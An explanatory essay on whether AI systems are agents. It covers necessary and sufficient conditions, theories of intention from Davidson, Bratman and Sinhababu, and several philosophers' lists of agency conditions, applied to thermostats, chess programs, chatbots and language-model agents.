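# Testing whether an AI system is an agent: necessary and sufficient conditions for agency

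## The test and the terms it uses

An agent is something that can act, rather than something that events only happen to or in, and agency is the ability to act. Someone who walks down a flight of stairs acts, but someone who trips and falls down them does not, even though the body ends up in the same place. Philosophers of action try to explain this difference. They mostly study human beings, but the question now comes up about machines too, partly because technology companies sell AI systems as "agents" and partly because some predictions of serious harm from AI concern systems that make plans and pursue goals.

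One argument for denying that a given AI system is an agent goes like this:

1. Nothing is an agent unless it has intentions.
2. This system has something like beliefs and something like desires, but it has no intentions.
3. Therefore this system is not an agent.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises must accept the conclusion. It is much harder to determine whether the premises are true. Philosophers disagree about whether agency requires intention. Whether a particular system has intentions is partly an empirical question, but investigating it requires first deciding what an intention is and which part of the machinery counts as the system.

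### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A necessary condition for agency is one that a thing must meet to be an agent. For example, having intentions is a necessary condition if nothing can be an agent without them. A sufficient condition is one that guarantees agency in anything that meets it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of a locked front door that, short of violence, can be opened only with the key. Using the key is a necessary condition of opening the door peacefully, so if nobody used the key, nobody opened the door that way. But using the key is not a sufficient condition, because someone can turn the key and find that the door is stuck because the wood has swollen.

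Sufficient conditions work the other way round. Being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk. Anyone who learns that Nellie is an elephant can conclude that she has a trunk, whereas someone who learns only that Nellie is not an elephant can conclude nothing, since mammoths had trunks as well. Applied to agency, the permitted inferences are these:

| | The system meets the condition | The system fails the condition |
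|---|---|---|
| Necessary condition for agency | No verdict follows | It is not an agent |
| Sufficient condition for agency | It is an agent | No verdict follows |

Meeting a necessary condition for agency does not prove that a system is an agent. Suppose that agency requires forming intentions, and an experiment shows that a system forms them. The system might still lack something else that agency requires, so concluding from this result alone that it is an agent would be a fallacy, known as affirming the consequent. Similarly, failing to meet a sufficient condition does not prove that a system is not an agent. Even if deliberating aloud about what to do is enough to make something an agent, dogs' inability to do so does not show that they are not agents.

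Meeting a necessary condition can still be evidence that a system is an agent, and it is stronger evidence when fewer non-agents meet the condition. If every agent has intentions, the probability that a system is an agent, given that it has intentions, equals the probability that it is an agent divided by the probability that it has intentions. If one system in ten is an agent and two in ten have intentions, finding intentions in a system raises the probability that it is an agent from 10% to 50%. If nine in ten had intentions, the same finding would raise it only to about 11%.

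Several conditions can each be necessary without being jointly sufficient. A list of conditions that is both necessary and sufficient amounts to a definition, such as the traditional definition of Cockneys as all and only the people born within the sound of Bow Bells. Showing that an AI system is not an agent requires only one necessary condition that the system fails.

But the condition has to be necessary in a strong enough sense. Many logic textbooks count "if p, then q" as true unless p is true and q is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that, on this reading, any truth is a necessary condition of everything else, so the sun's being made of gas is a necessary condition of elephants' having four legs. Arguments about machines could easily run into a similar problem. Suppose that every agent studied so far has been made of living cells. Then "if it is an agent,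 it has living cells" fits every known case and would rule out all machines, without explaining anything about agency. To avoid this problem, the claim about intentions has to mean that intention is part of what acting consists in, so that no possible agent could lack it, and only a theory of action can support that claim.

### Action, belief, desire and intention

In a very broad sense, a thing acts whenever it causes a change in something else, as acid does when it corrodes metal, and agency in that sense is nearly everywhere. Philosophers usually mean something narrower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard conception takes intentional action as basic and explains all other action by its relation to it. Suppose you turn on a light and unknowingly alert a burglar. Alerting him is something you did, though not intentionally, because it was the same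 event as your turning on the light, which you did intentionally. If your hand had jerked against the switch while you slept, the burglar would still have been alerted, but you would not have done anything. On the standard conception, then, a thing that cannot do anything intentionally never acts, even by accident.

Explanations of intentional action usually mention three kinds of mental state:

- A *belief* is a state whose job is to match how the world is. If someone believes there is milk in the fridge and there is none, the fault lies with the belief.
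- A *desire* is a state that favours some outcome but that other desires can outweigh.
- An *intention* is a state that settles what to do and guides action towards it. A woman may want to read this evening and also want to see a film, with no mistake on her part. Once she intends to see the film, she stops weighing the two and looks up the times.

These definitions describe what a state does. They don't mention brains or consciousness, so they leave open whether a machine could have such states. A state in a machine might do the same things as a human belief or desire but differ from it in most other respects, so writers on AI tend to speak of "something like" beliefs and desires.

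### From two states to three

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known version of the causal theory of action in his 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted as the opening essay of his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson argued that a person's reasons for acting cause the action, while many philosophers at the time thought that reasons explain an action without causing it.

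Davidson calls the *primary reason* for an action the combination of a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. For example, a woman who puts money into a vending machine wants a soda and believes that putting money in will get her one. Pro attitudes include desires, urges, moral views, tastes and passing fancies. They need not amount to a judgement that the action is worth doing. Davidson remarks that a man might have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it a good idea, even when he gives in.

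The desire and belief have to make sense of the action. Wanting a soda and believing that the machine sells them gives the woman a reason to put money in, but not to set the machine on fire. Making sense of the action is not enough, though, because a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. Davidson's main argument depends on this point. The woman might also need coins for a parking meter and know that the machine gives change. Either desire would then make sense of what she does. If she acted for the coins and not for the soda, something has to make that true, and Davidson's answer is that her desire for coins caused the action and her desire for soda did not.

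On the standard theory of action, an event is an action if the right mental states cause it in the right way. The right states are those that make the action reasonable from the agent's point of view. The phrase "in the right way" excludes deviant causal chains, in which the right states cause the right event by a fluke.

Davidson's 1963 version does not treat intention as a separate state. In one of his examples, a traveller wants to get to Katmandu, thinks the left-hand road goes there, and turns left at a fork. Davidson thought that saying the traveller turned left with the intention of getting to Katmandu only redescribes the turn in terms of that desire and belief, and does not name a third state. If he was right, the argument against machine agency is much weaker, because a system whose beliefs and desires caused its behaviour in the right way would need nothing further to act with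 an intention.

Davidson later gave this up because of intentions for the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes someone who intends to write a book review but has yet to open the book. That person plainly intends something, but there is no action yet for the intention to redescribe. By 1978 Davidson accepted that intending is a state a person can be in before taking any step, and that the same state is present during the action. In the introduction to his collected essays, he admits that he had expected intending to be simple to explain in terms of intentional action, but that intending had come to seem the more basic notion.

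In 1987 the American philosopher Michael Bratman went further, arguing that intentions do not reduce to beliefs and desires, because an intention controls conduct and persists until there is reason to reconsider it. In the resulting belief-desire-intention model, beliefs, desires and existing intentions lead to a new intention, which causes and guides the action. For example, the woman at the vending machine wants a soda and forms an intention to get one. Because she believes that the machine takes only coins, she then forms an intention to find some.

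According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency, most philosophers of action now accept that intention is a distinct mental state, although the two-state version, which uses only belief and desire, remains common in ethics and the philosophy of mind. The two-state version also has defenders in the philosophy of action, including Sinhababu (2013) in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*. The dispute matters for the argument about AI systems because a system can have working beliefs and desires and still lack the intention that agency requires only if intention is separate from both.

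### From the theory to a test for machines

*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a post from the research group Convergence Analysis, draws the test from this theory ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). The post bases its description of a dangerous system on a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who was concerned with systems that use models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. In this description, the models correspond to beliefs, the objectives to desires, and the plans to intentions.

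The post starts from the standard theory's failure to give sufficient conditions for action, since deviant causal chains satisfy every formulation that philosophers have tried. Davidson had become similarly pessimistic. A footnote in his 1963 essay looked forward to a statement of sufficient conditions, and he later called it optimistic. But the standard theory may still correctly describe some necessary conditions. If so, and if the three-state model improves on the two-state model, an AI system must have something like intentions, as well as beliefs and desires, to be an agent. The post then describes a system that would fail this test because it lacks the right mechanisms for forming intentions, even though it has a model of the world and evaluates different states of the world.

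A program for studying traffic might be such a system. It represents current conditions on a city's roads, predicts how traffic will develop, and scores each possible outcome by the average delay to drivers. If a score can count as a desire, the program has rudimentary beliefs and desires, but it never settles on a change to the traffic lights and carries it out. One might reply that a score isn't a desire if it never leads the program to act. In that case the program fails the earlier condition that an agent must have desires, so it is still not an agent.

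The standard theory specifies when an event is an action, while the test applies to systems. The definition of an agent as something able to act connects the two: if every action needs an intention behind it, a system that cannot form intentions cannot act, and so is not an agent. A person under general anaesthetic may be forming no intentions but is still considered an agent. To show that an AI system fails the test, one therefore has to show that it lacks the capacity to form intentions, not just that it had none at a particular moment. A few trials that turned up no intentions would be weak evidence that it lacks this capacity.

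The post's conclusion depends on the three-state model being the better one, on AI systems being able to have anything like mental states, and on the theory covering every kind of agency. Some philosophers think that simple organisms act without having any of these states. If they are right, a machine that failed the test might still be a simpler kind of agent.

### Language models and language-model agents

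Most of the AI systems whose agency is now disputed contain a language model, a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token in a text. Tokens are mostly words or parts of words. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers in the network until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions. To write, a program gives the network the text so far, picks a token in line with the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, call most current AI systems "essentially token-prediction machines". They add that the layers of such networks can hold higher-order patterns that work rather like categories, so the description doesn't settle how the network produces its predictions.

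A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, memory and a task. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call the added parts scaffolding. In a typical design, an ordinary program gives the model the task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the program carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model writes that the task is done or the program reaches a limit. Memory may be just a file of notes that the program gives back to the model later. The industry calls these systems agents, but the name does not settle whether they are agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the word for systems capable of goal-directed action with limited external control, and they do not require human-like mental states.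 A system could therefore be an AI agent in their sense without having any intentions.

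## Decide whether agency requires intention

The argument against machine agency starts from the premise that only things with intentions are agents. Whether that is true depends on what an intention is, and the most influential account is Michael Bratman's.

### What intentions do that desires do not

Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of plans, which are usually partial. People settle on an end first and fill in the details later. In one of his examples, a student wants to go to Tanner, a library, at noon more than she wants to do anything else then. She may still spend the morning seriously considering a concert instead. Even at noon she may not act on the desire, because she may not regard the matter as settled.

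Once she intends to go, however, the intention controls what she does, so at noon she sets off unless something stops her or she changes her mind. The intention also resists reconsideration. She stops weighing the concert against the library unless she learns something new. She now has to work out how to get there, so she reads the bus schedule and forms a more specific intention to catch a particular bus. Her intention to go also filters her other options. If a friend proposes lunch across town at noon, she has to decline or reconsider going to the library.

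Desires aren't subject to these demands. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) points out that he could rationally want both to play basketball today and to finish a paper today, knowing that he can't do both, but he couldn't rationally intend to do both. He adds that people sometimes settle on one of several options that their desires and beliefs make equally attractive. A driver going to San Francisco might find two highways equally good and simply pick one. It would then be odd for her to take the turn for the other, although her desires and her beliefs about the roads haven't changed. Bratman thinks that she has acquired a new state, an intention, which isn't made of desires and beliefs.

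People need such states because thinking takes time. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) consider an agent that could instantly compute, at every moment, which available action has the highest expected utility (the value of its possible results weighted by their probabilities). Such an agent would have little need to store its decisions. Real agents take time to compute this, and the longer they take, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine their assumptions. Someone with ten errands can run them in 3,628,800 different orders. If she compared the orders afresh at every street corner, she would run out of time for the errands. If she settles on an order in the morning, she avoids repeating the comparison, but she may keep to that order after it has stopped being the best.

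Intentions also help people coordinate with others and plan their own later actions. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, Bridewell gives the example of someone who intends to buy bread and can therefore plan, before leaving for the bakery, to have a sandwich for lunch the next day.

One recent objection to Bratman's account comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns the value of actions from their outcomes. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference abstract, disputes his view that a person deliberates about ends, forms an intention, and only then works out the means. In model-based reinforcement learning, the system also learns how likely each action is to lead to each new situation, and it chooses by simulating sequences of actions. Suppose a left button leads to screen X 70% of the time and to screen Y otherwise,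 with the odds reversed for a right button. If X gives 10 points and Y gives 2, pressing left earns 7.6 points on average and pressing right earns 4.4. If someone swaps the two point values and tells the system, it can work out, without pressing either button again, that right is now better.

Experimenters often observe this sort of sensitivity in tasks with several stages, and the abstract concludes that planning is simply simulation of this kind. If so, deciding is part of planning, the agent selects means and ends together, and Bratman has the order wrong for many choices. But a student who has simulated her day at breakfast and picked the 11:40 bus still needs some way to keep that choice in place until 11:40, since running the simulation again every minute would bring back the problem of time. The objection therefore bears more on when intentions form than on whether anyone needs them.

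### Whether intentions are made of desires and beliefs

Sinhababu accepts that intentions usually have the features on Bratman's list, but he denies that a third kind of mental state is needed to explain them. In his account, a person intends some outcome if:

1. she desires it;
2. she believes that a certain situation will arise, and that behaving in a certain way in that situation would make the outcome more likely;
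3. if she believed that the situation had arisen, this desire and belief would motivate her to start behaving that way, without further practical reasoning.

When the other two conditions hold, the intention is just the desire. Its motivational force is the strength of the desire multiplied by how much the person believes acting would raise the probability of fulfilling it. Suppose the woman at the vending machine has a desire for a soda with a strength of 10, and believes that paying would raise her chance of getting one from 0 to 90%. The force in favour of paying is 10 × 0.9 = 9. If her wish to keep her money exerts an opposing force of 4, she intends to get a soda. If it exerted a force of 12, she would still want the soda but would not intend to get it.

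Sinhababu then goes through Bratman's list. Intentions control conduct because a desire motivates action when combined with a suitable belief. They lead people to look for means because desires direct attention, so someone who wants to get to the library notices buses that go there. Resistance to reconsideration needs little explanation, in his view, because people leave most of their mental states alone until something prompts them. He also describes a woman who intends to leave her charming but thieving boyfriend and knows how he will plead with her. She may still change her mind when he does, because seeing and hearing him strengthens her desire to stay even though she learns nothing new. A theory that makes intentions out of desires predicts this. Bratman can reply that he claimed only a disposition not to reconsider, which can sometimes fail.

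The filtering of options is harder for Sinhababu to explain. He attributes it to beliefs about what one will do. A man who believes at eight in the morning that he will be in the library at noon won't plan to be elsewhere then, just as a man who believes that he won't be Pope at noon can't intend to issue a papal bull then. But people can intend to do things without believing that they will. Bratman describes a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookstore on the way home but doesn't believe that he will, because he knows he may well forget once he is on his bicycle. It would still be a mistake for him to also intend to ride home by a road that misses the store, and a belief that he lacks can't explain why. Sinhababu could answer that weaker beliefs exclude rival plans less firmly, as when someone walking to a bar keeps switching between vodka and tequila. That may well describe how people behave,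 but it doesn't explain why the cyclist would be making a mistake.

In 1998, the philosopher Michael Ridge proposed a different fix, which added to the combination a desire not to deliberate further about the question unless new, relevant information comes to light. Sinhababu thinks this predicts the wrong experience. Desires direct attention to their objects, so someone with Ridge's extra desire would keep watching her own mind for signs of deliberation. And a person with nothing better to do might not care whether she goes on deliberating, in which case Ridge would have to deny that she intends anything.

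If a reductionist account like this is correct, a system whose beliefs and desires are disposed to produce its behaviour already has intentions. Requiring intentions would then add almost nothing to the test, at most the connection to behaviour in condition 3. The traffic program that scores outcomes but never acts on the scores would lack that connection.

Sinhababu says that his three conditions are enough for intending, and that human intentions are in fact made of beliefs and desires. But he grants that someone could follow Bratman and build an artificial intelligence whose intentions aren't. So on his view, a machine that meets the conditions has intentions, and one that fails them might still have intentions of another kind. Someone testing a machine can therefore leave the dispute about human psychology open. The more pressing issue is how an intention has to be related to an action.

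### The player with two targets

Bratman uses a series of video games to argue against what he calls the Simple View, the claim that anyone who does something intentionally must intend to do that very thing.

He first imagines playing a single game in which he guides a missile towards a target. The game is hard and he doubts that he will succeed, but he is skilled, and he hits the target in the way he was trying to. He hits it intentionally, so the Simple View implies that he intended to hit it. This seems acceptable.

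Next he plays two such games at once, one with each hand. He hits target 1 and misses target 2. He hits target 1 intentionally, so on the Simple View he intended to hit it. But he was trying just as hard to hit target 2, with the same skill and the same doubts, so he must have intended to hit that as well. He could rationally intend both, because as far as he knew he could hit both.

Now suppose the two machines are linked, and he knows it. If he is about to hit both targets at once, the machines shut down, so he can hit either target but not both. Hitting either one earns a reward, and he decides to try for each. This can be sensible. If each shot has an independent 30% chance of being on course, playing one game wins the reward 30% of the time. Playing both wins it 42% of the time, when exactly one shot is on course, and shuts the machines down 9% of the time.

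Suppose he hits target 1, again through skill. He hits it intentionally, so the Simple View implies that he intended to hit it. Because he has the same attitude to both targets, the view also implies that he intended to hit target 2. But rational intentions must be what Bratman calls strongly consistent, meaning that the person could carry out all of them while all of the person's beliefs are true. These two intentions are not strongly consistent, because he believes that he can't hit both targets. The Simple View therefore implies that he is irrational for following a reasonable strategy. Bratman concludes that he hit target 1 intentionally without intending to hit either target.

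A defender of the Simple View might say that the player only intentionally hit *one of the two targets*, which he could consistently intend to do. Bratman replies that the player's perception of target 1 in particular guided one of his hands, and that he stopped because he saw that he had hit target 1. It would be different if he had fired a single shot at two targets close together, hoping to hit one or the other.

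Sinhababu's account offers another way to resist Bratman's argument. The player wants to hit each target, believes that moving each hand makes a hit more likely, and acts accordingly, so he meets Sinhababu's conditions for intending to hit each. Sinhababu attributes the oddity of inconsistent intentions to inconsistent beliefs about what one will do, and this player doesn't believe that he will hit either target. Bratman's argument thus depends on requiring intentions themselves to be consistent. He defends this requirement by pointing to their role in plans, because intentions that can't all succeed are no use for coordinating a day.

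On Bratman's view, the player did intend something, perhaps to try to hit target 1 and to try to hit target 2. Hitting target 1 falls within the *motivational potential* of that intention, his term for the things a person can do intentionally while carrying it out. The idea extends to side effects. Bratman imagines running a marathon in sneakers that are a family heirloom and noticing, as he runs, that he is wearing them down. He thinks he would be wearing them down intentionally but without intending to. One sign that he doesn't intend to is that he has no inclination to look for ways of wearing them down.

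An investigator could easily make the mistake this example illustrates. Suppose an AI system deletes a file, and the investigator searches its internal states and finds no intention to delete it. The deletion might still have been intentional, because the system might have intended to get a program running and knowingly deleted the file along the way. The system fails the condition for agency only if it is unable to intend anything at all.

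### Purposive agents and planning agents

The video-game argument does not rule out the weaker claim that anyone who acts intentionally intends something, but Bratman doubts this claim too in a footnote to the same paper. If someone unexpectedly throws him a ball and he reaches up and catches it, he catches it intentionally, whereas blinking at the ball would be a mere reflex. Yet he may not have formed any intention. He wonders whether a standing intention to protect himself from flying objects could explain why the catch differs from the blink, but does not decide. More than thirty years later, in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) still wrote only that "almost all" of our intentional activity takes place within planned activity.

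Bratman also distinguishes purposive agents, which act in pursuit of ends, from planning agents, which in addition settle some matters in advance and organise their later conduct around them. He thinks adult humans are both and many other animals are only purposive. A cat stalking a bird adjusts each step to what the bird does, but it need not have planned the hunt in advance. So Bratman's theory of plans explains what is distinctive about agents like us, and it allows for agents that make no plans.

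Purposive agency may extend to animals much simpler than humans. An entry on action in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates several levels of action and places purposeful activity below intentional action. Its example of purposeful activity, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed, is a spider moving its legs as it walks. If a boy tied strings to the legs and pulled them in the same pattern, the legs would move but the spider would not be walking. This contrast looks much like the one between a person who walks down the stairs and a person who falls down them, and Frankfurt could draw it without attributing plans, or even decisions, to the spider.

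Other philosophers would place some animals higher. *Agency, Intelligence and Reasons in Animals* (2019) argues that higher animals act intelligently, intentionally and for reasons, against a long tradition on which creatures without language are capable only of "mere behaviour". If this is right, and these animals don't plan, then acting intentionally doesn't require plan-states, the full-strength intentions in Bratman's theory.

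### Three readings of the condition

Both premises of the argument against machine agency contain the word "intention", and the argument is valid only if the word means the same thing each time. It would be easy to accept the first premise because an agent must surely direct its behaviour at something, and the second because a certain system keeps no plans from one day to the next. Nothing about the system's agency follows from those two claims. The word could mean any of the following:

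- a *goal-directing state*, which steers behaviour towards some outcome;
- a *decision*, which settles what to do now and guides the doing of it;
- a *plan-state*, which the agent holds over time, fills in with means, and uses to rule out other options.

A single human action can involve several layers of intention. Bridewell describes a model by the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie in which a person first forms a distal intention to get a pen from her desk. A proximal intention then picks out a particular pen, and a motor intention selects the movement for grabbing it. Distal intentions are close to plan-states, proximal intentions are close to decisions, and motor intentions steer the movement. The model describes how the three fit together in someone who has all of them, so it doesn't settle which of them an agent could do without.

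**Goal-directing states.** Very plausibly, every agent has states that steer its behaviour towards something. It is hard to say how a thing without such states differs from a falling body. This condition excludes rocks, rivers and acid, but spiders and infants reaching for toys meet it. Arguably even a thermostat does, because its setting steers the heating towards a certain temperature. If so, few AI systems would fail the condition.

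How much the condition excludes depends on whether the state has to represent the goal. In *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*, Millikan (2021) separates whether animals have purposes from whether they have cognitions and whether those cognitions are like ours. Blinking serves the purpose of protecting the eye, but the person who blinks need not have that purpose in mind. Having purposes of this kind can't be enough for agency, though it may be necessary. Requiring the state to represent the goal would exclude more systems, perhaps including the thermostat, but would make the condition harder to check.

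**Decisions.** A thermostat fails this condition because it has one fixed response to each temperature and never settles anything. The spider probably fails too. A dog that hesitates between two paths and then takes one may well pass. Infants are harder to classify. A newborn may fail, but an older baby who looks from one toy to another and then reaches for one seems to be settling something, at least in a rudimentary way.

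There is a reasonable argument that agents must be able to make decisions. On the standard conception of agency, only things that can act intentionally can act at all, and on Bratman's main proposal, acting intentionally requires intending something. His example of someone who catches a ball without deciding to weakens this argument but does not refute the condition, which requires only the capacity to form intentions. The catcher can still decide to do other things. But if one intentional action can happen without a decision, it is not obvious why there couldn't be a creature all of whose actions were like that. Anyone who thinks that a walking spider acts will also reject the condition. The ability to make decisions is therefore a plausible but disputed requirement. The argument against machine agency is most interesting when it relies on this requirement, because its first premise then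 has real support and a machine could meet the requirement for goals without meeting this one.

Requiring **plan-states** would exclude most or all nonhuman animals, infants, perhaps some adults with neurological conditions that prevent them from planning, and any machine that carries nothing forward from one choice to the next. As a condition on agency in general, it is hard to believe. A man who could no longer keep a plan in mind for more than a minute would still be acting when he picked up a cup and drank from it. The argument for plan-states from limited time shows only that agents who think slowly in a changing world do better with plans. An ideal agent that recomputed the best action at every instant could do without most plans and would still act.

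A system that lacks plan-states is therefore not a planning agent, but it could still be a simpler kind of agent. The distinction matters most to people who worry that an AI system will pursue a scheme over weeks or months, because they have good reason to look for plan-states in particular.

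## Compare the rival lists of conditions

Philosophers have proposed several complete lists of conditions for agency, most of which leave out intention. The same machine can meet all the conditions on one list but not those on another. Some lists require mental states or something like them, while others are based on how a system sustains itself, learns, and interacts with its surroundings.

### Lists that require mental states

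On the philosopher Christian List's definition, an intentional agent has:

1. representational states, or beliefs, which represent what things are like;
2. motivational states, or desires, which represent a situation to bring about or rank several such situations;
3. a capacity to pursue goals on the basis of these states.

List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, also treats corporations as goal-directed agents, so nothing in the definition requires a brain.

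List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives a checklist for free will with three items: intentional agency, different courses of action to choose from, and causal control over one's actions. His account of control also helps spell out condition 3, since a system might have a belief or desire that doesn't affect what it does. For List, a mental state makes the difference to an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it, and would still have acted with it in other, similar circumstances. For example, a committee member's intention to vote yes makes the difference to her raising her arm. The exact state of her neurons doesn't, because she would still have raised her arm if a few of them had fired differently.

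Almost anything with a sensor and a target might seem to meet the three conditions, so List also asks whether explaining the system as an agent is clearly better than explaining it some other way. A chess computer seems to choose when it considers the legal moves and picks the one its scoring function rates highest. But one can also describe it as a device that turns each position on the board into a particular next position, without mentioning goals or choices. List concludes that calling it a choice-making agent would read too much into it. He admits in a footnote that if the rule for reaching the next position can't be stated without the scoring function, the second description may just be the first one reworded. For human beings, there is often no workable alternative to explaining what they do by their beliefs and goals. List thinks the same would be true of an AI system too complex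 for anyone to explain in other terms.

Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, ask which AI systems might matter morally for their own sake. They describe three levels of agency:

- An *intentional agent* sets and pursues goals by means of beliefs, desires and intentions.
- A *reflective agent* can also form attitudes towards its own attitudes, and accept or reject them.
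- A *rational agent* can also assess whether its attitudes and actions are justified, and adopt principles as rules of conduct.

A smoker who wants a cigarette and sets off to buy some is an intentional agent. If she can also wish she didn't want cigarettes, she is a reflective agent. If she can ask whether she has good reason to smoke, and make it a rule never to buy a packet, she is also a rational agent. Each level might support a different moral claim. For example, a being with desires may be worse off when its desires are frustrated, and rational agents who can communicate can make agreements.

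Only intentional agency is a plausible requirement for agency in general, because a creature can surely act without examining its own desires. It is also the only entry on any of these lists that mentions intention. A system could have beliefs and desires that produce its behaviour but no further state that settles what to do. It could then be an agent by List's definition but not an intentional agent in Long and colleagues' sense, unless Sinhababu is right that intentions are made of beliefs and desires.

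### Lists that do without mental states

In 2004, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders argued that artificial systems can be moral agents even if they have no minds. They therefore needed conditions that a mindless system could meet. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, summarise the three that they chose:

- *interactivity*: the system affects its environment, and the environment affects it;
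- *autonomy*: it can function without direct control from outside;
- *adaptability*: it learns from past interactions and changes its behaviour accordingly.

The list doesn't mention goals. A spam filter seems to meet all three conditions if it sorts messages without supervision and learns from the ones users move out of the junk folder.

In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Van Lier criticises an even broader definition that Floridi and Sanders give in the same work. It counts anything that initiates a change in its environment as an agent. Floridi and Sanders accept that this definition doesn't distinguish a man from an earthquake, but Van Lier objects that it makes "agent" mean little more than "cause". The three conditions exclude earthquakes, which don't learn from earlier ones, but they don't require the control over one's own behaviour that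 she thinks distinguishes the man.

Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues drew up their conditions in 2009 with living things in mind. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, restate them as follows:

- *individuality*: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so marks itself off from its environment;
- *normativity*: what it needs in order to keep going determines what counts as success or failure for it;
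- *interactional asymmetry*: it is the source of its dealings with the environment, which it regulates by those norms.

Their model case is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Its metabolism builds the membrane and other parts that make it a separate thing. Because it has to maintain those parts, sugar is good for it and poison is bad. The bacterium also moves towards the sugar by its own activity, whereas a hospital patient fed by a nurse gets what he needs without being the source of what happens. The norms don't have to concern survival. Barandiaran and Almendros think a person's habits can also sustain an identity, such as that of a philosopher, and set standards for what the person does.

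Barandiaran and Almendros argue that ChatGPT fails all these conditions, though it fails interactional asymmetry only partly. People build and maintain it, and it isn't clear whether "it" refers to the text, the network or the hardware. Its developers choose the measure of error used in training, and nothing is at stake for ChatGPT when it gets something wrong. It responds only when prompted, and its fixed workings determine which responses are likely. Barandiaran and Almendros concede that running the model in a loop with tools and memory makes it more of a source of what happens, because it writes some of its own later input. But it still doesn't sustain itself or generate its own norms.

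They also say that language models "never 'realize' their mistake unless prompted". This is harder to defend for a language-model agent that runs its own code, reads the error message and fixes the bug. They could answer that someone else decided what the code was for, but their objection would then depend on where the goal came from rather than on whether the system can detect failure.

Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, reaches the opposite verdict from the same three conditions. He argues that AI systems are distinct from their environments, use computing resources to change them, and pursue goals that programmers gave them. He says the normativity condition holds "trivially". But as he states it, that condition requires a system to generate its own norms, and a programmed goal doesn't obviously qualify. He reads the condition much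 more weakly than Barandiaran and Almendros do, so agreeing on the list of conditions doesn't settle whether AI systems are agents.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, wanted a list that doesn't require life or consciousness. They start from humans and higher animals, and describe an agent as something that things can be "up to". Three factors shape what it does:

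- its *accessible history*, meaning what it has learned and achieved as an individual;
- its *adaptive repertoire*, meaning the ways it can interact with its environment, which it can add to or use in new ways;
- its *external environment*.

The agent's actions change these factors in turn. The agent must also form goals beyond those it evolved or was designed to have. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns from its peers to crack food open with a stone may start trying to crack open anything it finds.

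The bacterium is Barandiaran's model case of an agent, but it does not qualify on Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's list, which requires an individual history. They deny that single-celled organisms have the kind of autonomy that agents need, because the way such an organism reacts seems to depend wholly on its species and not on what it has been through.

### Four machines

The table applies the lists to four systems. The thermostat has a fixed target temperature. The chess program searches through moves with a fixed scoring function and doesn't learn from its games. The chatbot is a language model that answers prompts, with no tools and no memory between conversations. The language-model agent works on tasks people give it and keeps a file of notes from one task to the next. "Open" means the verdict depends on unsettled facts about the system's internal states. An asterisk marks a verdict that the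 people named did not give but that follows from their conditions.

| Conditions | Thermostat | Chess program | Chatbot | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List: beliefs, desires, capacity to act on them | No | No | Open | Open* |
| Long and colleagues: intentional agency | No | Open* | Open | Open, but more likely |
| Floridi and Sanders: interactivity, autonomy, adaptability | No* | No* | Yes | Yes* |
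| Barandiaran's conditions, as Barandiaran and Almendros apply them | No* | No* | No | No |
| Barandiaran's conditions, as Longin applies them | Yes* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil: history, repertoire, environment, new goals | No* | No* | No | Not yet |

A **thermostat** passes only on Longin's reading, because it has a target and uses power to reach it. It nearly meets List's definition, since it has a sensor reading, a target and a switch, but List rejects it because a mechanical explanation works just as well. Long and colleagues set aside the broad sense of "agent" that covers thermostats. The thermostat can't learn, so it fails on adaptability and on accessible history. It also fails Barandiaran's conditions as he and Almendros apply them, because someone else set the target and a cold room doesn't threaten the thermostat.

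A **chess program** meets Longin's conditions because it has a goal, but it would fail Barandiaran and Almendros's because the goal is its programmers'. It fails List's because one can explain it without mentioning choice. Long and colleagues say roughly that an intentional agent has mental states representing what is, what ought to be and what to do. The program has something for each (the current position, a score for each outcome and the selected move), but it isn't clear whether these count as mental states. Long and colleagues exclude very simple programs that learn noughts and crosses, but count systems like MuZero, which learns a model of a game and plans with it, as progress towards agency. A chess program that doesn't learn also fails Floridi and Sanders's conditions. One that improved by playing could meet them, but it would still fail Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's model because it would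 lack goals of its own.

**Chatbot.** Floridi has described systems like ChatGPT as having agency without intelligence. Whether a chatbot is adaptable depends on what counts as learning. Wissuchek and Zschech count both its adjustments to a user's feedback and its further training. If only a lasting change during use counts, this chatbot is not adaptable, because the numbers in its network stay fixed while it runs. It also keeps no history of its own, which is one reason it fails Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's model.

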